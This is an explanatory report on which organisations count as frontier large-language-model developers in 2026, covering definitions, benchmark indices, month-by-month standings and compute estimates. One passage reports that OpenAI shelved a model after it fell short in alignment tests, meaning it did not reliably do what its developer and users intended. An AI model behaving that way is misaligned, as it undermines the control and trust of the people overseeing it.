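# Which AI developers are at the frontier of large language models, and whether Google and DeepMind count as one

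## What counts as a frontier developer

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or close to the highest capability reached at the time. Published lists agree on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but on hardly anyone else. Some of the disagreement arises because standings shift within weeks. More of it arises because people use "frontier" in at least three senses and don't clearly distinguish between the team that trains a model, the firm that owns the team and the firm that owns the chips, which are often separate.

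### Language models, training and inference

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given some words, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. This loop produces both a chatbot's answers and the code that an AI agent writes. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers, and the largest published models have trillions of them.

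Training is the search for good values for a model's parameters. In pre-training, developers run the model over a very large amount of text, compare its guess for each token with the token that actually follows, and adjust the parameters to make the right token a little more probable. In post-training, the model then attempts tasks, such as repairing software, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to good results. For example, *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports that a model built by the Chinese company Moonshot AI has 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token, and was pre-trained on 15.5 trillion tokens.

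A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb estimates six operations per active parameter per token, two to predict the next token and four to work out the correction. Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so its training compute is 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

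Inference is running the finished model for users. It takes two operations per parameter per token, so a thousand-token answer from Kimi K2 takes about 6 × 10^13 FLOP, a tiny fraction of the compute used in training. Some 46 billion such answers would use as much compute as the whole of pre-training. A service with a billion users, around as many as OpenAI has, would reach that total after 46 answers per user. The research group Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimated that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly equally between inference and research and training combined.

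Developers use several makes of chip, so comparing their fleets requires a common unit. Epoch AI uses the H100-equivalent (H100e), based on a widely used Nvidia chip that performs at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run known by mid-2026, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That would take one H100 8,000 years at full speed and 100,000 of them a month, though in practice it would take longer because chips never run at their peak for weeks on end.

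Few organisations can afford to train frontier language models. The compute used to train them has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Costs have risen more slowly because chips have become cheaper per operation. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the increase at a factor of 2.4 a year and the cost of the most advanced models at hundreds of millions of dollars each. Developers need even more money than that, because the final training run is the smaller part of research spending. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

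A company can get a strong model without paying to train one. Kimi, for example, is an open-weight model, which means that its developer, Moonshot, publishes its parameters for anyone to download. Running or adapting Kimi does not make a company a frontier developer, however good its product, because Moonshot did the training.

### Three meanings of "frontier"

The most natural way to define a frontier developer is by the measured capability of its models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced in July 2023, takes this approach. Its *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that beats every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A developer can therefore trail the current leader by most of a year and still qualify. The Forum says it chose a broad definition to include more organisations.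 The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK government published in 2024, are stricter. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining frontier model* that they refer to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

Either version needs a measure, usually a composite index, which combines many tests into a single score. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge in its Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says the index may not suit every use.

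Frontier can also be defined by training compute. Epoch AI's *AI Models* database counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. This definition doesn't depend on anyone's choice of tests, but developers seldom publish how much compute they used. Epoch AI grades its own estimates, and the ones it labels "speculative" may be off by a factor of 30 in either direction. A model with a speculative estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP could have used anywhere from under 2 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^27, so it's unclear whether it belongs in the top ten.

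The legal definition also rests on compute, but it uses a fixed threshold. Under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The EU sets a lower threshold and avoids the word "frontier". The California Department of Technology quotes a definition of "frontier developer" that includes anyone who has "initiated the training of" such a model, so a company can qualify before it finishes one. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, models far behind the best will eventually cross the threshold too.

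Moonshot shows how much these meanings can differ. On capability, it qualified as a frontier developer in July 2026, when it released Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) claimed frontier-level performance but acknowledged that the model trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A company's claims about its own product are weak evidence, but outside testing also supports this one. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that K3 came second only to Fable 5 on one test of office work.

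Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* probably does not meet California's definition of a frontier model. Its model card gives 104 billion active parameters. At roughly six operations per active parameter per token, pre-training would reach 10^26 operations only after about 160 trillion tokens, ten times as many as K2 was trained on. This is an inference from the model's size, and reinforcement learning, which also counts toward the threshold, could close part of the gap. The company's own statements are consistent with the estimate. US export controls keep the best chips from Chinese developers, and Fortune (2026) quotes Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, as saying "we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute". Moonshot says K3 converts compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2 did.

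### Labs, parents, suppliers and investors

A lab is the team that trains the models, such as Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini. A parent company owns the lab and can direct it. Google DeepMind's parent is Alphabet, though most people, including Epoch AI, just say "Google". A supplier rents out computing power without owning the lab or its models, as the cloud company CoreWeave does for OpenAI. An investor holds shares in the lab but does not run it; the Japanese group SoftBank has a large stake in OpenAI.

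Some labs, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, have no parent company. Both rent nearly all their chips, and who supplies their compute matters more to them than to a lab with a rich parent.

One company can also hold several of these roles at once. Google rents chips to Anthropic and holds shares in it, but also owns a lab that competes with it. SpaceX owns the lab SpaceXAI, and in 2026 it agreed to let Anthropic use all of Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the deal, which also covers part of a second site, at up to $15 billion a year. Counting chips by owner therefore credits SpaceX with machines that are training Anthropic's models.

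Chip ownership is a poor guide to which developers are at the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but Oracle does not train frontier models. A parent company's chips are also not all available to its AI lab. Google rents much of its compute to other firms and uses more of it for internal work such as recommender systems, the software that picks what to show each user. Even specialists are unsure how much is left for Google DeepMind. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cautions that the line between frontier work and the parent's core business is not clear-cut.

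### The developers

These ten come up again and again.

- OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, and rents its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave.
- Anthropic makes the Claude models, mostly on chips rented from Amazon and Google.
- Google DeepMind is the unit of Google that builds Gemini.
- Meta Superintelligence Labs is the unit of Meta behind the Muse models. Its October 2026 family can compete at the frontier, Meta told Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*.
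- SpaceXAI makes Grok. Its name was xAI before SpaceX bought it.
- Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, makes the open-weight Kimi models.
- Z.ai, also Chinese, makes the GLM models. In October 2026 its GLM-5.3 led the open-weight field on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills.
- Alibaba, the Chinese retail and cloud group, makes Qwen. In August 2026 Willison (2026) marvelled at a Qwen model of 27 billion parameters that came within a point of far larger Chinese rivals on the Artificial Analysis index.
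- DeepSeek, one of those rivals, became famous with its R1 model in January 2025. Its V4 Pro has 1.7 trillion parameters.
- ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, appears in a review by Epoch AI among the developers with enough hardware for large-scale training.

### How the purpose changes the list

A regulator needs a test that a company can apply to itself and that a court can check. Training compute suits this because, as Rijo puts it, it is "easy to count and hard to fake". It is easy to count only for the developer, since outsiders face Epoch AI's factor-of-30 uncertainty. A regulator can also accept a list that includes a mediocre model, because a false alarm results in some paperwork.

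Someone forecasting competition between labs cares less about today's scores than about who will have the means to compete in two years. In 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that compute would concentrate in a handful of developers, and gave as examples OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI efforts inside Google and Meta. Such a list would include a lab with a middling model and an enormous data centre, but might leave out a small lab with one brilliant release.

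Comparisons of safety practice include some companies for reasons other than the capability of their models. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It starts with those that have the most capable models, then requires at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, which secures a place for the French developer Mistral. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition although the company had no top-ten model at selection time. The index omits Moonshot and ByteDance. The institute used a leaderboard from April 2026, three months before Kimi K3, so Moonshot's omission is weak evidence of where the company stood by the summer. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covers a broader range of companies, including IBM and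 the image-generation company Midjourney.

Membership in a body such as the Frontier Model Forum also depends on a company's willingness to join. The Forum's *Membership* criteria include the ability to "develop or deploy at scale" frontier models and a commitment to safety. The words "or deploy" allow companies that mainly sell other people's models to qualify.

| Developer | Frontier Model Forum members | Epoch AI compute estimates, 2026 | Future of Life Institute index, 2026 | Stanford CRFM index, 2025 |
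|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| SpaceXAI (xAI) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral | no | no | yes | yes |
| Z.ai | no | no | yes | no |
| Amazon | yes | no | no | yes |
| Microsoft | yes | no | no | no |
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Midjourney | no | no | no | yes |
| Moonshot, ByteDance | no | no | no | no |

Moonshot is on none of the four lists, even though it released one of the best models in the world a few months earlier. A developer's absence from a list doesn't always mean it was judged to fall short of the frontier. Epoch AI says it started with US developers because it knows them better, and that leading Chinese labs belong in its scope in principle.

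Customers can ignore most of this, because they only need a model that does the job at a price they can afford, and the right model varies by task. In July 2026 the technology chief of DoorDash, a delivery company, said it gives "lower-level work" to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. In the autumn, the best models from Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot scored within the margin of error of one another on the office tasks in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*. A customer's list may also include Cursor, a start-up whose coding agent, Composer 2, competes with the labs' own products. Cursor used Kimi to help build Composer 2, so on a list of frontier developers the credit for the underlying model goes to Moonshot.

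### The decisions a list-maker has to take

Once the purpose is settled, the remaining decisions come in a sensible order, starting with the evidence that is easiest to check.

1. Which measure of capability to trust, and how many months a developer may trail the best model before it drops off.
2. Whether compute, money and staff can earn a place for a developer whose current models fall short.
3. Whether to adopt a legal definition, or only to note whom the law covers.
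4. Which organisations count as separate actors. Google DeepMind is the hardest case, because it began as a company of its own and kept some independence after Google bought it, so its history has to come before the verdict.
5. Whether to name developers that are not at the frontier yet but could get there within a few years, first in the US and Europe and then in China, where limits on chips make the question a different one.

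## Comparing developers by their models

To compare developers by capability, a list-maker looks up the score of the best model each has trained on a composite index, then works out how long ago the world's best model had that score. Google ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in February 2026, seventh in early September and first again in late October. Most of this movement came from new releases, but some came from changes to the index.

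### The procedure

1. Choose a composite index and write down its version.
2. Take each developer's highest-scoring model, provided the developer trained it.
3. Record the date, whether the public can use the model, and its effort setting, which controls how long it reasons before answering.
4. Find the date when the best model in the world first reached that score on the same version. The time since then is the gap in months.

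The last step matters because each index's point scale is arbitrary. A ten-point lead can be large on one index and trivial on the other, but leads measured in months can be compared across both. The Artificial Analysis index is the better guide to who leads this week, because the firm tests new models around the day they launch. Epoch AI's index goes back to GPT-4, so it is better for measuring the pace of progress.

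### How the Artificial Analysis index is built

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests in four categories. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 on 27 October, it gave each category a quarter of the weight. Four tests carry 15% each. In AA-Briefcase, a model works through multi-week business projects, and in FrontierCode, it changes the code of real software projects. Terminal-Bench-Science consists of scientific research tasks, and AA-Omniscience tests factual recall. A third of AA-Omniscience's weight depends on how rarely the model makes up an answer. The other five tests carry 5% or 10% each.

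Most tests produce a percentage, but AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, as in chess, based partly on comparisons of two models' work on the same task. Artificial Analysis converts the rating to a percentage by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1812 becomes 65.6%, which adds 9.8 points to its total. The judges in these comparisons are models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the firm samples from all three to reduce any bias towards a judge's own model family.

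Small leads on the index mean little. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks and makes up 15% of the index, so a model that solves five more of them gains about one point.

Artificial Analysis keeps the questions or answers of some tests private so that developers can't train on them. Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2 on 4 September, with such tests making up 40% of it, twice their share in version 4.1. The share rose to 45% in version 4.3 and 60% in version 5.

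### How Epoch AI infers difficulty

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks, including old ones that today's models have maxed out. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows a logistic curve, an S-shape that climbs from 0 to 1 as capability rises:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates every C, D and a together, choosing the values that best reproduce all the scores it has collected.

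The fit works because the same models take several benchmarks. Suppose one model scores 50% on an easy test and 12% on a hard one, and that a is 0.1 for both. The curve gives 12% when difficulty exceeds capability by about 20 points, so the hard test is about 20 points harder than the easy one. Suppose a second model takes only the hard test and scores 50%. It must be about 20 points more capable than the first, even though the first did poorly on the only test they share. The second model should score 88% on the easy test.

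Epoch AI then rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. When it launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon", the evaluation group METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete. At that rate, a model with an 8-point lead can complete tasks about three times as long.

A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score, and the scores of older models can shift slightly when Epoch AI adds new data. The margins of error are wide. In Epoch AI's data from spring 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6 with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 158.2 with an interval from 155.4 to 165.8. Part of that error probably affects all models alike and cancels out in a comparison, but a difference of a point or two is still too small to rank developers by.

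### Turning points into months

In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 ECI points, or four months. That implies progress of 24 points a year, but the same data also support a slower rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 142.0 in February 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in April 2026, a rise of about 15 points a year. At that rate, 8 points take a little over six months. Epoch AI illustrates an 8-point gap with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released eight and a half months apart.

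These figures differ because the world record rises in jumps. GPT-5 still held the record on 17 November 2025, with a score of 150.0. Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153.5 the next day, and GPT-5.5 Pro had raised it to 159.4 by 23 April 2026. From just before the first of these jumps to just after the last, the record rose at about 22 points a year, close to the rate that Epoch AI's averages imply.

When a new best model comes out, other models immediately fall further behind in points, but their lag in months grows only as time passes. Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 with 151.6 points, a score that Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. That day it trailed the best model, GPT-5.4 Pro, by 6.1 points. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 7.8 points, but Kimi was still only five months behind. To find a model's lag in months, it's therefore better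 to look up when an earlier model first passed its score than to divide the gap in points by the rate at which top scores rise.

If no date is available, the rate used to convert points into time should at least be recent. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about Anthropic and OpenAI, gave ECI scores of about 174 for both companies' best public models in late November. The record had risen nearly 15 points in seven months, or 25 a year. At that pace, an 8-point gap equals just under four months. Dividing by the older rate of 15 points a year would overstate every gap in time by two thirds.

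### The standings in 2026

Three developers were almost level at the start of the year. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* reports scores of 50 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 49 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 48 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In February, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 57 and led Claude Opus 4.6 by four points, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

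For the next seven months, Google released only models in its smaller Flash class, while several other developers caught up. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six developers with a model above 50 on 17 July: Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot, SpaceXAI, Z.ai and Meta. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had one in early June. On 4 September, Google ranked seventh, behind the same six.

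Google's recovery took four weeks. On 30 September, Gemini 4 Argon scored 53, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Gemini 4 Carbon followed on 28 October, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked it first.

Carbon ranked first on a one-day-old version of the overall Intelligence Index, which averages nine tests. It scored 59 points to Claude Opus 5.5's 58 and led four of the tests: two of knowledge and reasoning, one of scientific research and one of office automation. It did not lead in coding or in knowledge work as a whole, and it came second to Opus 5.5 on the firm's separate index of coding agents. At that point, Google had opened Carbon only to selected users.

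The lead lasted less than two weeks, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and Artificial Analysis gave it 65 points. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place in mid-November. On 18 November, Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) placed Google's newest model third with 61 points. Artificial Analysis' announcements from then until 1 December covered a small open-weight model, robotics and a safety index, so the order was the same at the start of December.

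| Date (2026) | Index version | Best scores by developer | Google's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4.0 | OpenAI 50, Anthropic 49, Google 48 | third |
| February | 4.0 | Google 57, Anthropic 53, OpenAI 51 | first |
| 17 July | 4.1 | Anthropic 60, OpenAI 59, Moonshot 57, SpaceXAI 54, Z.ai 51, Meta 51 | below sixth |
| 4 September | 4.2 | order only: Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot, Z.ai, Google | seventh |
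| 30 September | 4.3 | OpenAI 53, Google 53 | in the top three |
| 27 October | 5 | Anthropic 58, OpenAI 57, Google 50, Moonshot 46 | third |
| 28 October | 5 | Google 59, Anthropic 58, OpenAI 57 | first |
| 18 November | 5 | Anthropic 65, OpenAI second, Google 61 | third |

### Scores from different versions

The scores in that table are not all comparable, because the tests changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57 in February and 30 in September, although the model was the same. Claude Fable 5 similarly scored 60 in July and 50 on version 4.3.

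A new version can also change the order. On version 4.3, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. A month later, the same three models were no longer tied on version 5, with Astra at 57, Argon at 50 and Fable 5.1 at 49, according to a table published by Google DeepMind.

Google disappeared in July partly because Artificial Analysis (2026) had shifted version 4.1 towards agentic tasks in June. In these tasks a model uses tools over many steps, and Google was weaker at them. On that version, only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model that scored 51 or above before June, so Gemini 3.1 Pro, the clear leader in February, falls short. Google also stood still while other developers released models.

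Anyone who keeps a list over time needs to store the index version next to each score. In *AA Intelligence Index*, the machine-learning writer Raschka does this with a script that checks the version before updating any number and stops if anything doesn't match. Alongside version 5, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index, which has one continuous scale for comparisons over time.

### Tuning for the tests

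Developers know which benchmarks people watch and can train their models on similar tasks, which can raise scores faster than general ability. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the gap in ability between open and closed models is larger than the gap in their scores.

The results of version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index fit that suspicion. Private tests made up 45% of the weight in version 4.3, and the best open-weight model trailed the leader by 3 points. They made up 60% in version 5, and the best open-weight model trailed by 12. That model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters Moonshot had yet to publish. But version 5 also added harder science and coding tasks, and a weaker model would fall behind on those even if its developer had never tuned it for any test, so the scores don't show how much of the wider gap comes from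 tuning.

Developers also choose which results to show. In Google DeepMind's table, Carbon beats three rival models on 14 of 17 benchmarks, whereas it won only four of nine at Artificial Analysis. One of the 14 is Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, on which Carbon scores 65%. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67%, but the table leaves Kimi out. The main reason to prefer independent testers' numbers is that they report bad results along with good ones.

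Even a fairly calculated average can hide a decline on an individual test. GPT-6 Astra scored 6 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the Intelligence Index, but about 45 Elo points lower on GDPval-AA, a test of office tasks from 44 occupations. Artificial Analysis (2026) noticed that Astra took only about half as many steps per task on GDPval-AA.

### Effort settings and substitute answers

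A model's score on the index can vary widely with how long it is allowed to think. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists five settings for that model, with scores of 57, 55, 55, 52 and 43. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *Google* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 59 on its highest setting and 35 on its lowest. Gemini 4 Neon ranged from 61 to 44, while Carbon ranged only from 60 to 54.

A fair comparison of developers uses each model's highest setting, since the question is what the developer can build. That setting is called "high" for Carbon, "xhigh" for Neon and "max" for Opus 5.5. When version 5 launched, Opus 5.5 cost $10.04 per task at its highest setting, about ten times as much as at its lowest. Someone choosing a model for everyday use may care more about the middle settings.

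Some scores combine answers from two models. Claude Fable 5 has safety filters for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and when one triggers, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported that this happened in about 8% of the tasks in the Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. Artificial Analysis counted the substitute answers. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how another testing firm, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one with the substitutes and one that penalised refusals. The mixing matters little for a list of developers, because Anthropic made both models.

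### A snapshot or a rule

A snapshot makes a developer between releases look weaker than it is. Google's seventh place in September accurately reflected that customers could get better models from six other companies, but within a month it was wrong as a measure of what Google could build.

Snapshots can also change overnight. On 27 October, a list of every developer within five points of the leader would have included Anthropic and OpenAI but not Google, which was eight points behind. On 28 October, it would have included Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

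A steadier rule admits any developer that was within a set number of months of the best model at some point in the past year. With a limit of three months, six developers qualify or probably do:

- Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each led the Artificial Analysis index during the year.
- Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57 on 16 July. No model had beaten 56 before Claude Fable 5 took the lead on 9 June, so Moonshot was about five weeks behind.
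- Meta's Muse Spark, released on 8 April, scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index. Claude Opus 4.6 had passed that score two months earlier.
- SpaceXAI is a borderline case. Artificial Analysis sets the 54 points of Grok 4.5 beside GPT-5.5, which was eleven weeks old at the time, but a slightly older model may already have reached that score.

With a six-month limit, the list grows quickly. Alibaba qualifies because its Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, five months after Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level. Z.ai probably qualifies as well. Its GLM-5.2 reached 51 points in June, and February's leader scores lower on the same index version, which suggests the record passed 51 in the spring. DeepSeek may qualify too. The August edition of DeepSeek's V4 Pro received 36 points from Artificial Analysis in September, between the scores of February's leader (30) and June's (50).

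| Rule | Developers it admits |
|---|---|
| Above 50 points on 17 July | Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot, SpaceXAI, Z.ai, Meta |
| Within five points of the leader on 27 October | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Within five points of the leader on 28 October | Google, Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Within three months of the best model at some point in the past year | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Moonshot, Meta, probably SpaceXAI |
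| Within six months of the best model at some point in the past year | the same six, plus Alibaba, probably Z.ai and possibly DeepSeek |

Three months over the past year is the best of these for a list that should last longer than a news cycle. It keeps Google on the list through its bad summer without admitting nearly every large developer. But it is slow to drop anyone. Had Google released nothing after February 2026, it would have stayed on the list until the following February or later. A reader who wants to know who is ahead today still needs the snapshot, so the list should show both, with dates.

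### Models the public can't use

The indices cover models that outsiders can test, but developers have other models, some of which they release only to chosen users. Claude Mythos 5, for example, was never open to independent testers. However, it shares a base model with Fable 5, which adds filters, and Anthropic says the same of Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2. Fable's score is therefore a fair guide to Mythos's performance on subjects the filters don't cover, but may be too low on those they do.

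Other models are never released. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, reported in September that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which fell short of the company's standards in tests of alignment (whether a model does what its developer and users intend). OpenAI's best public model in October was therefore still GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September. The shelved model was presumably more capable, but it has no public score, so nobody can say how many more points OpenAI would have had in the October standings if it had been released.

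In November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of every base model it has made since GPT-3.5, including an unreleased internal model, measured on OpenAI's own code. Pretraining loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability a model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower figure means better prediction. Parekh reads the values off the chart as about 0.78 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.73 for the internal model. The drop from the newest public model to the internal one is slightly larger than the drop between OpenAI's September and November flagships, which puts the company roughly one release ahead of its own products.

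How fast pretraining loss falls also affects how many months a gap between models represents. METR (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Parekh's figure is fifteen times, but he compares with the previous three years, when loss barely moved, whereas METR's longer baseline probably includes the large drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. By either figure, a developer that stops improving its loss now falls behind on that measure much faster than it would have two years ago. But developers can't be ranked by loss, because each company measures it on its own data and it doesn't capture what a model gains by reasoning before it answers.

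Mathematics offers a different kind of evidence, since anyone with the skill can check a proof. In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems, using a proof from an internal Anthropic model. Later that month, on 26 October, OpenAI released an AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. On 23 November both companies released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P versus NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Aaronson (2026) tells the story in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

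Proofs like these show that a developer has reached a very high level. They are much weaker evidence of who is ahead, because the outcome depends on which problems a company chose and how much computing power it used on them. A company without a famous proof may not have tried. Google, for example, has a system called AI co-mathematician, which Epoch AI's data list as unreleased. Google also reports that Carbon and GPT-6 Astra both scored 72% on RiemannBench, a mathematics benchmark, and that Argon scored 76%.

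Unreleased models are best used to correct the public rankings. They can justify keeping a developer that has slipped just below the cut-off, if there is a proof or a published measurement as evidence. They shouldn't decide the order near the top, because companies choose what to reveal, and those that reveal less would rank lower for it.

### Is it a two-company race?

Parekh wrote in November that the frontier had become "a two-horse race" between Anthropic and OpenAI. Some results support this view. The two companies were tied on Epoch AI's index, held the top two places at Artificial Analysis, and produced the autumn's proofs. On 27 October they also held the top five places between them on the new version 5.

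By the next day Google had the top place. Its three strongest models of the autumn, Argon, Carbon and Neon, came out within seven weeks. In mid-November the last of them was four points behind Fable 5.2 and ahead of Opus 5.5, which had been Anthropic's best model two weeks earlier, so Google was only weeks behind Anthropic. Judged by public models, three companies are at the frontier at the end of 2026. The case for only two rests on unreleased models and mathematics, where Google's position is less clear.

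Scores drop clearly after those three. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 46 points on version 5 in October, and Artificial Analysis gave Meta's Muse Wonder 44 in November. The gap in months is smaller than the difference in scores makes it look. Claude Opus 5 topped the index with 61 points in the summer, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, but it scores only 44 on version 5. Fable 5.1, the leader in early September, scores 49. Kimi's 46 would therefore have been at or near the top in August, which puts Moonshot roughly two to four months behind.

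First places on individual tests are spread across more developers. When version 5 launched, Anthropic's models led four of the nine tests, OpenAI's led two, and Google's, Moonshot's and Meta's led one each.

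## Comparing developers by compute, money and staff

A developer's chips, money and researchers help show what it can build next. Unlike benchmark scores, which measure what it has already built, these resources can't be increased by training on test questions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind probably led in these resources at the end of 2025. Anthropic has since narrowed OpenAI's lead. Outsiders can only guess how much of Google's compute goes to Google DeepMind.

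A developer's compute, money and staff only loosely predict how well its models perform. Moonshot built one of the best models of 2026 without access to the best chips. Google fell to seventh place in September even though it probably owned more AI compute than any other company. But it returned to first place within two months, which would have been harder for a lab without comparable resources.

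### Compute at the end of 2025

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much compute five US labs were using in December 2025. The estimates cover research, training and inference, and include chips a lab rents as well as those its parent company owns.

| Lab | Median estimate, December 2025 | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25–2.19 million | its own figures for electrical power |
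| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chip purchases and a guess at the lab's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chip purchases and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX's statements about its data centres |

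Epoch AI gets the intervals from simulations. It gives every uncertain input a range, draws a value from each range, calculates the result and repeats this many times. The median is the middle result, and 90% of the results fall inside the interval.

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that it is very uncertain which had more compute. If the errors in the two estimates are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, there is nearly a 40% chance that Google DeepMind had more. Anthropic's interval overlaps OpenAI's too, but Epoch AI is almost certain that Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money.

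The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates roughly 16 million were running worldwide, so even the richest labs together used well under half of the world's AI compute.

### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its power capacity over time. It had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI uses 1.95 GW for the 2025 figure, after small corrections for possible errors.

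The number of chips this power can run depends on the type of chip. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but provides as much computing power as 2.53 H100s, so a megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,210 H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's mix of old and new chips follows Nvidia's sales, which gives an average of about 890 H100e per megawatt. Multiplying that by 1,950 megawatts gives about 1.74 million H100e.

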